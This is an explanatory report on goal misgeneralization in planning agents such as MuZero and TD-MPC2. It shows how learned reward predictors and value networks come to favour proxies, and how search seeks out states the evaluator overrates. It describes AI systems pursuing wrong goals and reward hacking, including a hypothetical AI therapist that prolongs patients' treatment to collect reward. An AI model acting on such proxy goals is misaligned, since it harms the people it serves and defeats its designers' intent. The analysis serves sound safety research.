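# Goal misgeneralization in the learned reward and value predictors that planners use

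## Planners, reward predictors, value networks and misgeneralized goals

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure in which a system trained on the correct reward keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Most work on it comes from reinforcement learning, where a system acts, receives a number called the reward after each step, and adjusts itself to collect more. In the usual example, a policy (a learned function that maps a state directly to an action) learns to go where the reward always is during training, and keeps going there after the reward has moved.

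Many strong systems use planning rather than relying on a policy alone. They predict the results of several courses of action and take the one with the best score. The functions that assign the scores are also trained, so they can learn to favor a feature that merely correlated with reward in training. The consequences differ somewhat from those of a policy with a wrong goal. Such a policy repeats learned behavior in new situations, while a planner with a wrong scoring function looks for high scores wherever they occur, including in states unlike anything in its training data, and it may be very good at reaching them.

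### How a planner chooses an action

Planning starts from the current state. A transition model takes that state and a candidate action and returns the state that should follow. It may be learned, or it may be an exact simulator, such as the rules of chess. Running it again on its own output gives an imagined sequence of states. A reward predictor, often called a reward head, estimates the reward of each imagined step. The imagining has to stop somewhere, and the number of steps before it stops is the lookahead horizon, H. For everything after that point a value network supplies one number, its estimate of the total future reward from the last imagined state. The score of the plan is

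$$\text{score} = \hat r_0 + \gamma \hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}\hat r_{H-1} + \gamma^{H}\,\hat v(s_H)$$

where the hats mark predictions and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, use this score in a system for controlling simulated robots (their value network also takes the last action as an input). The game-playing system MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced, computes the same quantity inside a search tree.

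Suppose a planner with H = 3 and γ = 0.9 compares two plans. Plan A has predicted rewards 0, 0 and 1 and ends in a state with predicted value 2, so its score is 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 2, or about 2.27. Plan B has predicted rewards 1, 0 and 0 and ends in a state with predicted value 1.5, so its score is 1 + 0.729 × 1.5, or about 2.09. The planner chooses A. If the value network had predicted 2 instead of 1.5 for B's final state, B would have scored about 2.46 and the planner would have chosen it. Overestimating that one value by about 0.24 is enough to change the agent's choice.

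The value network often contributes most of a plan's score. It supplies 1.46 of plan A's 2.27 points. On Atari games MuZero uses a discount of 0.997, so a value estimate five steps ahead still counts at about 98.5% of its size. In Go, chess and shogi there are no rewards before the end of the game and no discount, so the score of a line of play is the value network's estimate of the position it reaches. This report therefore uses the word "evaluator" for the reward predictor and value network together, or for whichever of them a planner uses to score plans.

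These planners cannot score every possible plan. TD-MPC2 samples action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them, shifts the distribution towards the high scorers, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. It also takes some candidate sequences from a policy prior, a policy network that tells a search which actions to try first. It then executes only the first action and plans again from the resulting state. MuZero builds a tree through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the current state and, at each node, takes the action with the highest sum of two terms: its average score so far, and a bonus that is larger for actions favoured by MuZero's own policy prior and shrinks with repeated visits. The simulation then adds one new node, scores it, and averages the result into every step on the path. MuZero used 800 simulations per move in the board games and 50 in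 Atari.

### What each part learns from

The reward predictor has the simplest lesson. For every recorded step, training compares its estimate with the reward that the environment paid.

A value network can be trained on two kinds of target. One is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards that followed. MuZero's board-game version uses the final result, scored as −1, 0 or +1. The other is a bootstrapped target, used by TD-MPC2, which adds the reward just received to γ times the network's own estimate for the next state. On Atari, MuZero combines the two by adding several observed rewards to the search's value estimate for the state reached after them. Bootstrapping lets the network learn from short fragments of experience, but the network's errors enter its own targets. TD-MPC2 computes its targets with a slowly changing average of earlier versions of the network.

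The transition model learns from observed steps, though how directly depends on the system. TD-MPC2 works with a compressed internal code of each state, and training pushes the predicted code of the next state towards the code of the state that did follow. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simplifies the whole objective of this family of systems to three squared errors:

$$\|\hat r_t - r_t\|^2,\qquad \|\hat Q(z_t,a_t) - y_t\|^2,\qquad \|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2$$

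Here z is the encoding of a state, a is the action, Q̂ is the value network and y is its bootstrapped target. MuZero has no counterpart to the last term. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that MuZero's transition model learns only from the accuracy of the rewards, values and policies predicted along the imagined path. Its imagined states therefore need not resemble real ones.

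All these errors concern states that the agent visited, so they constrain the networks' outputs at other states only through whatever regularities the networks happened to learn. If a feature was present at every rewarded step and absent at every other step, a reward predictor that responds to that feature fits the data as well as one that responds to the real cause of the reward.

### Planning when acting and planning only in training

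Hamrick and colleagues distinguish decision-time planning, which uses the model to select actions, from background planning, which uses it to improve a policy. TD-MPC2 plans at decision time. MuZero does both, since it also trains its policy network to imitate the search's output.

Dreamer plans in the background. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents its third version, which generates short imagined trajectories inside a learned model and uses them to train an actor (the policy) and a critic (the value network). In the real environment, the actor alone chooses actions, "without lookahead planning". Dreamer's predecessor PlaNet did plan when acting, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, so background planning and planning when acting can use quite similar models.

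Dreamer's critic learns largely from imagined trajectories whose rewards are themselves predictions, so during training a mistake in the reward predictor passes into the critic and from there into the actor. After training, no part of the agent searches new states for high scores, but the remaining policy may have a misgeneralized goal in the familiar sense. A decision-time planner, by contrast, runs its evaluator on imagined states at every move, in every new situation. It can respond at once to a changed goal or use extra computing time, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) notes that it "inherits the model's errors afresh at every step".

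### Capable but misdirected

The commonly used definition comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent trains to maximize a reward R, and then the environment changes so that its observations are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now collects little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward R′. The paper calls R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective. Goal misgeneralization requires a proxy, a feature or goal that was correlated with reward in training but may not be elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a proxy goal as one that induces optimal behaviour similar to the intended goal's in most training situations but radically different in some novel ones.

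Langosco and colleagues test whether a policy appears to optimize a goal by comparing how probable its behaviour is under a mixture of agents, each pursuing some reward function, and under a mixture of "devices", which are policies without a goal. A policy misgeneralizes if its test reward is low and, on average over the behaviour it produces, the agent mixture gives the higher probability. In a small grid maze, a policy that walked reliably to where the goal used to be was classified as an agent with probability 0.9999. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when its starting point moved.

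A policy that gets stuck in new conditions has a capability failure if it behaves incompetently without pursuing a wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with goal misgeneralization in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the experimenters flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided every obstacle while following it and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe its past reward. This is goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues infer the goal from behaviour and do not require the agent to represent it internally. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they also require that the system be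 capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

Neither definition is easy to apply strictly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that Langosco and colleagues formalize goal-directedness but do not formally define low reward. Langosco and colleagues also concede that the mixtures quickly become intractable in large environments. In practice, researchers name a plausible proxy and test experimentally whether the behaviour fits it.

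In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct, but the system scores poorly on it in new conditions. When the reward is badly specified, the system scores well on it while doing something the designers did not want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that, after feedback on their answers, became better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct but no better at producing correct ones.

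Distinguishing goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification takes care when the system is a planner. A planner maximizes predicted reward, so a wrong reward predictor does damage in the same way as a badly written reward function that a system exploits. The classification depends on where the error arose. If the environment gave the correct reward and training produced a wrong predictor, the designers specified the reward correctly, and the case is goal misgeneralization. But theorems about optimizing against imperfect reward functions still apply to it.

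### An evaluator does not act

Both definitions are about behaviour, but an evaluator does not act. A reward predictor, for example, only maps a state and an action to a number, so it produces no trajectory on which to run the test that distinguishes agents from devices.

A learned evaluator's proxy goal can show up in its scores. An experimenter can build states that differ in one feature and check whether the score changes. Langosco and colleagues used this method to find that their critic gave high value to the end of a level whether or not the coin was there. The proxy can also show up in the behavior of a planner that uses the scores. The planner's skill comes from its search and transition model, while its goal comes from the evaluator, so only the agent as a whole is capable but misdirected.

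Inferring a goal from either kind of evidence takes some caution. If reward usually follows a state, a high value for that state is not evidence of a wrong goal, because the value network is trained to predict future reward. Its prediction also assumes a particular policy from that state onward. Dreamer's critic, for instance, estimates the return that the current actor would obtain. When a planner heads the wrong way, the cause may be the policy prior rather than the evaluator, since the prior steers the search towards certain actions before the evaluator has scored anything.

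### Three faults that produce the same bad plan

Even when the policy prior is innocent, a planner can prefer a bad plan for quite different reasons.

Random scoring error means that the evaluator scores some states too high and others too low, with no relation to any feature of the task. Hafner and colleagues saw a simple case of this when a reward predictor and critic with random initial weights predicted large rewards that could delay learning. They fixed this by starting the output weights at zero.

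A reward predictor that has learned a proxy makes systematic errors. For example, if every delivered parcel in training lay on a blue mat, the predictor may give a high score to an empty blue mat.

If a planner predicts the wrong future, the error is in its transition model, and the evaluator may be accurate. For example, if a learned model of a maze predicts that the agent can pass through a thin wall, the planner will choose the route through the wall because the evaluator correctly assigns reward to the cheese behind it.

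*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines this last fault. Two transition models are exploitable if one policy has a higher return than another under the first model but a lower return under the second. When one of the models is the true environment, a planner that trusts the other can pick the worse policy. Reward hacking has the same definition, with two reward functions in place of the two transition models. The paper also proves that every case of model exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking, in which the transition model is correct but a wrong reward function reverses the ranking of the same two policies. A bad choice between two plans is therefore not enough to tell whether the transition model or the reward function was wrong.

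Replacing predicted outcomes with real ones can show whether a planning error comes from the transition model or the evaluator. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) scores identical candidate plans twice, once on the outcomes that the model predicted and once on the outcomes that occurred. The transition model is at fault if using the real outcomes corrects the ranking, and the evaluator is at fault if the ranking stays wrong. Retraining the evaluator from a different random initialization should then help distinguish random error from a learned proxy, since random errors will fall on other states while a proxy that the data favour will probably recur.

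Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, describes a planner that failed because of how it scored imagined outcomes. The planner moved an agent towards a goal in a simulated two-room arena, and reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. The transition model does not seem to explain the failures, because its error 75 steps ahead was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved, and the planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead. The planner's score, which it tried to minimize, was the squared distance between the imagined final state and the goal in the model's internal representation. This score rose with true distance at close range, levelled off at about 80 units and fell beyond about 120, so moving away from the goal could improve it. Replacing only this score with a learned estimate of the number of steps to the goal raised success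 on the distant goals to 98%. The evidence comes from one toy environment with one training run per model. It shows a fault in the scoring but not goal misgeneralization, because the original score was a fixed formula that was never trained on reward.

The sorting can also break down when errors in the transition model cause errors in the scoring. Singh tried his learned score on a second model whose predictions were less accurate. The score's error was 74% larger on imagined states than on real ones, because it had been trained only on real states and the transition model gave it states of a kind absent from its training data.

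## Why search finds the states where a predictor is wrong

A planner scores many plans and acts on the one with the highest score, so it tends to choose plans that its evaluator overrates and pass over those that the evaluator underrates. The more plans a search compares, the more likely it is to include one that the evaluator badly overrates.

### A corridor with a coin and a wall

In this constructed example, an agent moves left or right along a corridor. Reaching a coin gives it a reward of 1 and ends the episode. In every training level, the coin is at the right-hand end of the corridor.

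The reward predictor sees two features, "at the wall" and "at the coin", multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. In training the two features always appear together. The wall fills more of the agent's view, so let its feature have size 2 and the coin's size 1. The only demand that the rewarded steps place on the weights is then

$$2\,w_{\text{wall}} + w_{\text{coin}} = 1$$

The weights (0, 1) satisfy this and give all the credit to the coin, as the designer intended. The weights (0.5, 0) also satisfy it but ignore the coin. Gradient descent from zero weights ends at the solution nearest to zero, which is 0.4 for the wall and 0.2 for the coin. The predictor then fits every training step exactly, but 0.8 of the reward it predicts comes from the wall.

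At test time, the wall is nine steps to the agent's right and the coin is four steps to its left. The planner looks nine steps ahead, which is far enough to reach either, and uses no value network. With a discount of 0.9, walking to the wall scores 0.8 × 0.9⁸, or about 0.34, and walking to the coin scores 0.2 × 0.9³, or about 0.15. The planner walks to the wall and collects nothing. With the intended weights, the coin would have scored 0.73 and the wall 0.

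### A better transition model can make the result worse

Now suppose that every step in the corridor is a jump over a gap. The transition model misjudges one jump in ten, independently of the others, and an agent that falls is out of the episode. The agent's chance of completing its walk depends on the distance and on the model:

| Reward predictor | Where the planner heads | Model fails on 10% of steps | Perfect model |
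|---|---|---|---|
| Credits the coin | Coin, 4 steps away | 0.9⁴ = 66% | 100% |
| Credits mostly the wall | Wall, 9 steps away | 0.9⁹ = 39% | 100% |

The better model helps when the reward predictor is correct, but when the predictor is wrong, the planner goes from falling into a gap 61% of the time to reaching the wrong place every time. An observer would have classed most of the early runs as capability failures, whereas every run after the improvement shows goal misgeneralization.

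Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) make this argument in general terms in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They consider an agent that plans with a learned transition model and a learned reward model. Improving the transition model would probably reduce the agent's capability failures, but if the reward model is systematically biased, doing so could also increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. They conclude that measures which usually improve generalization may be useless or harmful in such a case. They do not test this experimentally.

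The harm from the better model depends on what happens at the wrong goal. In the corridor, the agent earns nothing whether it falls or reaches the wall, so the better model does no harm. If reaching the wall broke something worth 1, the better model would raise the expected damage from 0.39 to 1.

The argument also requires the evaluator to give wrong scores to states that the transition model predicts correctly. If poor predictions cause the scoring errors, as they did with Singh's learned score, a better transition model would probably reduce those errors.

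### The best-looking plan of many

An unbiased evaluator can still mislead a planner. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed this for decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average.

The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out. Write v for true values and ṽ for estimates, and let i* be the option with the highest estimate and i′ the option that is truly best. Then

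$$\tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i'} - v_{i'}$$

The first inequality holds because no option is truly better than i′, and the second because no estimate is higher than the one for i*. The last expression is the error in one unbiased estimate, which averages zero. On average, the estimate for the chosen option is therefore at least as high as its true value.

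Its size is easy to calculate when all n options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed with spread σ. It is then σ times the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. With density f and cumulative distribution F this is

$$\int v \, n \, F(v)^{n-1} f(v)\, dv$$

Smith and Winkler report an overrating of 0.85σ for 3 options and 1.54σ for 10. The formula gives about 2.5σ for 100 and 3.2σ for 1,000. Real planners compare this many plans. TD-MPC2, for example, samples 512 action sequences in each of six rounds for every action it takes.

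These figures probably exaggerate how much a planner overrates the plan it chooses. Smith and Winkler point out that overrating shrinks when the errors of different options rise and fall together, and when the options truly differ in value. The network is likely to make similar mistakes about plans that end in neighbouring states, so 512 plans amount to far fewer independent draws.

Overrating also does not always lead to a bad choice. If all the plans are equally good, the planner's choice does not matter. Suppose instead that the plans' true values and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviation σ. The best-scoring of 100 plans then scores about 3.5σ above average, and its true value is about 1.8σ above average. The best-scoring of 10 has a true value only 1.1σ above average. Under these assumptions, more search still finds better plans, although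 the planner overestimates their value.

This changes when the evaluator's errors are larger in some states than in others, as they usually are for a network that has seen some kinds of state often and others hardly at all. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, each with a true value of zero. Ninety lead to familiar states, where the errors have a spread of 0.2, and ten lead to unfamiliar states, where the spread is 1. One of the ten unfamiliar plans scores highest in about 97% of decisions. Even if every unfamiliar plan is truly worse by 0.5, one of them still scores highest more than 80% of the time. The evaluator in this calculation is unbiased in every state. The planner still favours unfamiliar states because the errors there are larger and it selects plans whose errors are favourable.

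### What more data repairs

Random error shrinks with more data. The spread σ of an average over N independent observations is proportional to 1/√N, so four times as much data halves both σ and the overrating.

The error from a proxy that fits all the data does not shrink in this way. In the corridor, each further training level with the coin at the wall repeats the equation 2w_wall + w_coin = 1. A million such levels leave the same solutions as one, and gradient descent from zero still ends at the same weights. A single level with the coin away from the wall, in which the agent visits both places, adds two new equations, w_coin = 1 and 2w_wall = 0, and leaves only the intended solution. A large network also needs data of a different kind, and one counterexample will seldom be enough.

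Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, separate the same two sources of error, noise and bias, in a different field. They study organizations that fit a model to past records, use it to choose the best treatment for each person, and then use a model again to estimate how much the new choices will help. If noise is the only problem, the organization can solve it by training the model that makes the choices on one half of the data and the model that evaluates them on the other half. But a model of the wrong form stays biased no matter how much data it is trained on. A flexible model can be biased too, because regularization, the penalty that keeps it from fitting noise, pulls its estimates towards zero where data are scarce. This bias may be small on the historical data but large on the cases that the new choices create.

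Researchers tested a published method for assigning refugees to cities on a simulated population in which no assignment could do better than a random one. Its estimated employment gains were stable at around 60%, similar to the 22–75% reported in studies of real refugees. The experiment involved single decisions without lookahead, but it is relevant to how far one can trust an evaluator that passes a test on held-out data. Such a test covers states like those in the training set, and a planner may select different kinds of states.

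### How the lookahead horizon divides the score

The value network's share of a plan's score depends on the horizon H. Its estimate has weight γ^H, while the reward predictions have a total weight of 1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1), which equals (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9:

| Horizon | Total weight of reward predictions | Weight of value network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 steps | 2.7 | 0.73 |
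| 10 steps | 6.5 | 0.35 |

If no reward prediction is wrong by more than δ and no value estimate by more than ε, the error in a plan's score is at most

$$\delta\,\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^H \varepsilon \;=\; \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^H\left(\varepsilon - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The right-hand form shows that a longer horizon lowers the largest possible error if ε is larger than δ/(1 − γ), which is 10δ here. With ε = 2, going from one step to ten lowers that error from 1.9 to about 1.35 if δ = 0.1, but raises it from 2.3 to about 3.95 if δ = 0.5.

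Lengthening the planning horizon is useful when the reward predictor is more accurate than the value predictor. If both have learned the same proxy from the same data, a longer horizon only shifts weight from one wrong estimate to another. The benefit also depends on the planner predicting future states correctly, which is harder over a longer horizon.

### The H-step bound and the error it leaves out

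Several papers put these errors into one inequality that limits how much worse a planner can be than the best possible policy. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, a modification of TD-MPC2, prove such a bound as their Theorem 3.1. With the terms multiplied out and the symbols simplified, it is

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\frac{2C+\varepsilon_{\text{search}}}{1-\gamma^H}\;+\;\frac{2\gamma^H(1+\gamma^2)}{(1-\gamma^H)(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_{\text{value}}$$

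$$C=\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\Big[R\,\big(\gamma+2\gamma^2+\dots+(H-1)\gamma^{H-1}\big)+H\gamma^H V\Big]$$

The loss is the gap between the return of the best possible policy and the planner's return after many rounds of training. On the right, ε_model is the transition model's largest error for any state and action, measured as the greatest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment give to any event. It appears in C, which adds up the error from imagining the wrong states over H steps, where R and V are the largest possible reward and value. The term ε_search is how far the search falls short of the best plan under its own score. The last term contains ε_value, the largest gap between the value network's estimate and the true value of the learned policy prior.

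The planner's loss is at most a weighted sum of model error, search error and value error. A longer horizon shrinks the coefficient of the value error and increases the number of steps in C.

The theorem that Lin and colleagues use has no term for error in the reward predictor. Their formula for a plan's score uses the true reward r, and they state in the appendix that the proof leaves out reward error because training can usually guarantee that the reward function is known. But their system learns its reward predictor together with its transition model and value network. They took the theorem from *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020), whose version has no reward-error term either.

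The missing term is easy to add. A reward predictor that errs by at most δ per step can distort an H-step score by δ(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ). Like C, this error enters the bound multiplied by 2/(1 − γ^H), which gives

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\cdot\delta\,\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma} = \frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

*Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots, 2020) proves a bound that includes error in the cost function, which the paper uses in place of a reward function. A single number, α, limits both this error and the error in the transition model. The bound contains the term 2α/(1 − γ), which is the same at every planning horizon H, along with model-error terms that grow with H and a value-error term that shrinks as H grows.

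With γ = 0.9, a reward predictor with errors of up to 0.1 can reduce return by up to 2, whether the planner looks one step ahead or fifty. The theorem behind the TD-MPC2 analysis leaves out this reward-error term, which is the most important one for a study of learned proxies.

These bounds don't predict what a planner with a proxy will do. In the corridor, the reward predictor is wrong by 0.8 at both the wall and the coin, so the bound permits a loss of 16, although the agent can earn at most 1. The bounds also use the largest error over all states, so a value network that is wrong only in one state the planner never considers gets the same ε as one that is equally wrong everywhere. Lin and colleagues call a companion theorem "quite loose" for this reason.

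### What differs from a policy with the wrong goal

A planner's evaluator scores states that the agent never enters, and an error in one of them can change the next action, whereas a policy's mistake in a state matters only if the agent gets there. TD-MPC2 predicts about 9,200 states to choose one action, using six rounds of 512 sequences, each three steps long. If the evaluator overrates one of these states, the agent may move towards it at every decision.

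An experimenter can also query a planner's evaluator directly. Two queries would be enough in the corridor, where the reward predictor returns 0.8 for standing at the wall without a coin and 0.2 for standing at the coin without a wall. With a policy, the experimenter has to run the agent in new levels and infer the goal from where it goes. Ngo and colleagues' example of an agent whose goals are easy to locate is PlaNet, which refines its plans by scoring many imagined action sequences with a separate reward model, but they add that it is unclear which representations its networks learned. An experimenter who knows which network holds the goal still has to work out which states to test.

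Planning also makes the goal easier to replace. Sikchi and colleagues added safety constraints to the planner's objective when they deployed it, including constraints that may change over time. A policy without planning would have needed more training. But both the reward predictor and the value network have to be replaced. If someone swaps only the reward predictor of a planner with H = 3 and γ = 0.99, the settings Lin and colleagues use, the old value network still estimates the return from the last imagined state onward under the old reward, and that estimate has a weight of 0.97.

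Finally, the harm can grow with the planner's abilities. The effect of a better transition model appeared above, and more search can have a similar effect. Suppose the corridor planner has a perfect model, draws n random sequences of nine moves, and carries out the best-scoring one in full. Only one of the 512 possible sequences reaches the wall, while 92 of them reach the coin at some point. With the predictor that credits mostly the wall, the results are:

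| Sequences sampled | Agent gets the coin | Agent goes to the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 2% |
| 100 | 82% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 86% |

A weak search does well here because it rarely finds the plan that the predictor overrates most. This depends on the layout, because if the wall were nearer than the coin, even a weak search would find the wall, and more search would make little difference. Whether real planners get worse in this way is an empirical question, and Hamrick and colleagues have measured the effect of search budget in MuZero.

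The contrast with policies is limited, because a single network trained without explicit planning might still learn to represent outcomes and compare them internally. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that trained networks can develop the necessary elements, but they call the extent to which this happens an open question. Such a policy could also search for high scores, and nobody could query or replace its evaluator.

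### Policies also exploit their critics

One objection is that policies trained with a critic have the same problem. Actor-critic training moves the policy toward actions the critic scores more highly, so if the critic overrates an action, the policy learns to take it. This is also a search for high scores, but it uses gradient steps instead of comparing plans.

The objection is right about training, but continued training in the real environment tends to correct the error. When the policy takes the overrated action, it receives less reward than the critic predicted, and the critic's estimate falls. After training, the policy acts without the critic, but a decision-time planner still selects plans by their scores, and disappointing results no longer change the evaluator that assigns those scores.

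This difference shrinks in some settings. A policy that learns from a fixed dataset cannot try an overrated action and find out that it is bad. Dreamer's actor can likewise exploit errors in the reward predictor until real experience corrects them. In both cases, the policy itself learns to exploit the predictor's errors.

Planning can also interfere with correcting these errors during training. Lin and colleagues observe that a policy that follows its value estimates greedily goes straight to an overrated state and so exposes the error. A planner with accurate lookahead may choose a better action and never visit that state. The error then stays in the value network, where it can mislead the planner when planning starts from a different state. They demonstrate this in a constructed six-state example, which shows that the mechanism is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

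### When deeper search corrects the evaluator

A second objection is that search often corrects bad value estimates, which is much of the reason to plan. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) shows that if the model and rewards are exact and the value estimates are wrong by at most ε, a planner that looks H steps ahead loses at most 2γ^H ε/(1 − γ^H). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, this bound falls from 18ε for one step of lookahead to about 1.1ε for ten. Sikchi and colleagues conclude that lookahead helps when errors in the value network outweigh errors in the transition model. They expect this when data are scarce, and in their experiments lookahead greatly reduced the amount of data the agents needed.

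The corridor can illustrate such a repair. Suppose the planner has a perfect model and a correct reward predictor, but its value network learned in training to expect a reward at the wall and estimates 0.9^(d−1) at a distance of d steps from it. With three steps of lookahead, the planner cannot reach the coin, so its choice depends on the value network. Going right scores 0.43 and going left scores 0.23, so the planner heads for the wall. With four steps, the plan to the left reaches the coin and scores 0.73, so the planner goes left even though the value network's error is unchanged.

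Longer search fixes the error because it reaches a state where a correct reward predictor assigns a reward. If the reward predictor has also learned to reward the wall, giving it 0.8 of the credit, the coin adds only 0.15 to the score of the plan to the left. The plan to the right scores at least 0.34 at every horizon, so the planner never turns around.

This limit applies strictly in board games, even when the rules supply a perfect model. In Go, only the value network scores a line of play until the line reaches the end of the game, no matter how many moves the search looks ahead. The Go program KataGo can therefore search deeply and still lose encircled groups of stones that its value network rates as safe.

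## A reward predictor that scores a means as an end

The reward predictor in the corridor credited the wall because the wall and the coin always appeared together. A reward predictor can also go wrong by crediting something that regularly comes before the reward. Suppose an agent needs a key to open a chest, and only opening the chest earns a reward. A value network should give a high score to holding the key, because a reward is close, but a reward predictor should give nothing for picking it up. If the reward predictor's output includes a little of the key's value, the planner may count that value many times, because a plan's score adds predicted reward at every step and predicted value only once, at the end.

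### Three states and a small mistake

Van Roy's Stanford lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), work through an example with three states. The common state has a reward of 0. The instrumental state, which matters only as a way to reach another state, has a reward of −1. The terminal state, which the designer wants for its own sake, has a large reward M. In each state the agent can stay or move. Moving out of the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε. Moving from the instrumental state always leads to the terminal state, and from there the agent returns to the common state.

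The agent should maximize its long-run average reward per step. Take M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves spends 100 steps on average in the common state and one step in each of the others, so a round trip takes 102 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step.

Now suppose that the reward predictor is right everywhere except at the instrumental state, where it predicts M/20, or 5, instead of −1. A round trip then appears to earn 105, or 1.03 per step, but staying at the instrumental state appears to earn 5 on every step:

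| Behaviour | True reward per step | Predicted reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Go to the instrumental state and stay | −1 | 5 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |

The best plan under the wrong predictor is to go to the instrumental state and stay there permanently, which is the worst possible behaviour under the true reward. The predictor scores the terminal state 20 times higher than the instrumental one, but the agent can visit the terminal state only about once in 102 steps, while it can collect the smaller predicted reward on every step.

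An error much smaller than M/20 would also make the planner stay. It stays whenever the predicted reward at the instrumental state exceeds εM/(1 + ε), which is 0.99 here, or just under 1% of M. With ε = 0.001, the threshold is 0.1% of M. But M/20 is enough only if ε is below 1/19. At ε = 1/15, the value Van Roy uses to draw the example, the predictor would have to assign more than M/16.

An ordinary accuracy check could easily miss an error of this size. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a predictor that outputs 1 instead of −1 at the instrumental state, and is correct everywhere else, accounts for 99.96% of the variance in reward along the route of an agent that always moves. A planner that maximizes the predictor's output would still never leave the instrumental state.

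### The theorem and its assumptions

The example comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, who prove a more general result about it. They say that a proxy reward function r̂ conflates reward and value if, after rescaling and shifting, it is a blend of the two:

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

Here r is the true reward and V\* is the value of each state under the best policy, measured relative to the long-run average. The constants c > 0 and k do not affect which policy ranks highest. The number β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation, and at β = 1 the proxy is the value function.

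Suppose that the degree of conflation is at least β\* for all M and ε, where β\* can be any positive number. The theorem states that for large enough M and small enough ε, every policy that maximizes average proxy reward has a true average reward of −1. The proof shows that ε < β\*/3 and M > 9/β\*² are sufficient, so 10% conflation guarantees the failure if ε is below 1/30 and M is above 900.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the proof guarantees the failure only when conflation is above 30%, but calculating the averages directly shows that about 2% is enough to cause it.

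The theorem applies only to the three-state example and assumes that the agent maximizes the undiscounted long-run average exactly. Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings, where a learned reward function is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. They leave a general theorem to future work, but suggest that an environment should be vulnerable if it has some high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often and other states with low reward but high value that it can visit as often as it likes.

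One hypothetical case is an AI therapist that helps patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder resist their compulsions for longer and longer periods. If the learned reward function credits each short period of resistance, the therapist may get the most reward by prompting short periods forever, because the reward stops when a cured patient leaves.

How an agent receives credit for progress determines whether that credit merely guides it along the route a person would take. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1999 method by Ng, Harada and Russell that adds rewards for progress without changing which policies are best. The undiscounted form rewards the agent for entering a promising state and subtracts the same amount when it leaves, so staying there adds no reward. The predictor in the three-state example instead rewards the agent again for every step it stays.

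### How a reward function acquires the error

Marklund and colleagues trace the error to a common way of learning reward functions, in which a person watches two short clips of behaviour and chooses the better one. The learning method assumes that the choice depends only on the rewards inside the clips, but people also consider what is likely to happen next. A clip of a robot approaching a treasure looks better than one of it walking away, although neither contains a reward. If each comparison shows two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward function equals the person's value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, this produces an average reward of −1 whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 for ε = 0.01.

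*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) shows that a learner can distinguish means from ends if its model of the person's choices includes the future reward the person expects.

Planners such as MuZero and TD-MPC2 learn reward from the environment, not from human choices, and an agent that passes through the instrumental state on every trip records a −1 there each time. Their training data therefore include the correct reward for that state. The predictor could still make the error in a state that looks unlike the recorded ones, or because it predicts similar rewards for neighbouring states, one of which has a large reward. Neither the theorem nor the example shows how often this happens.

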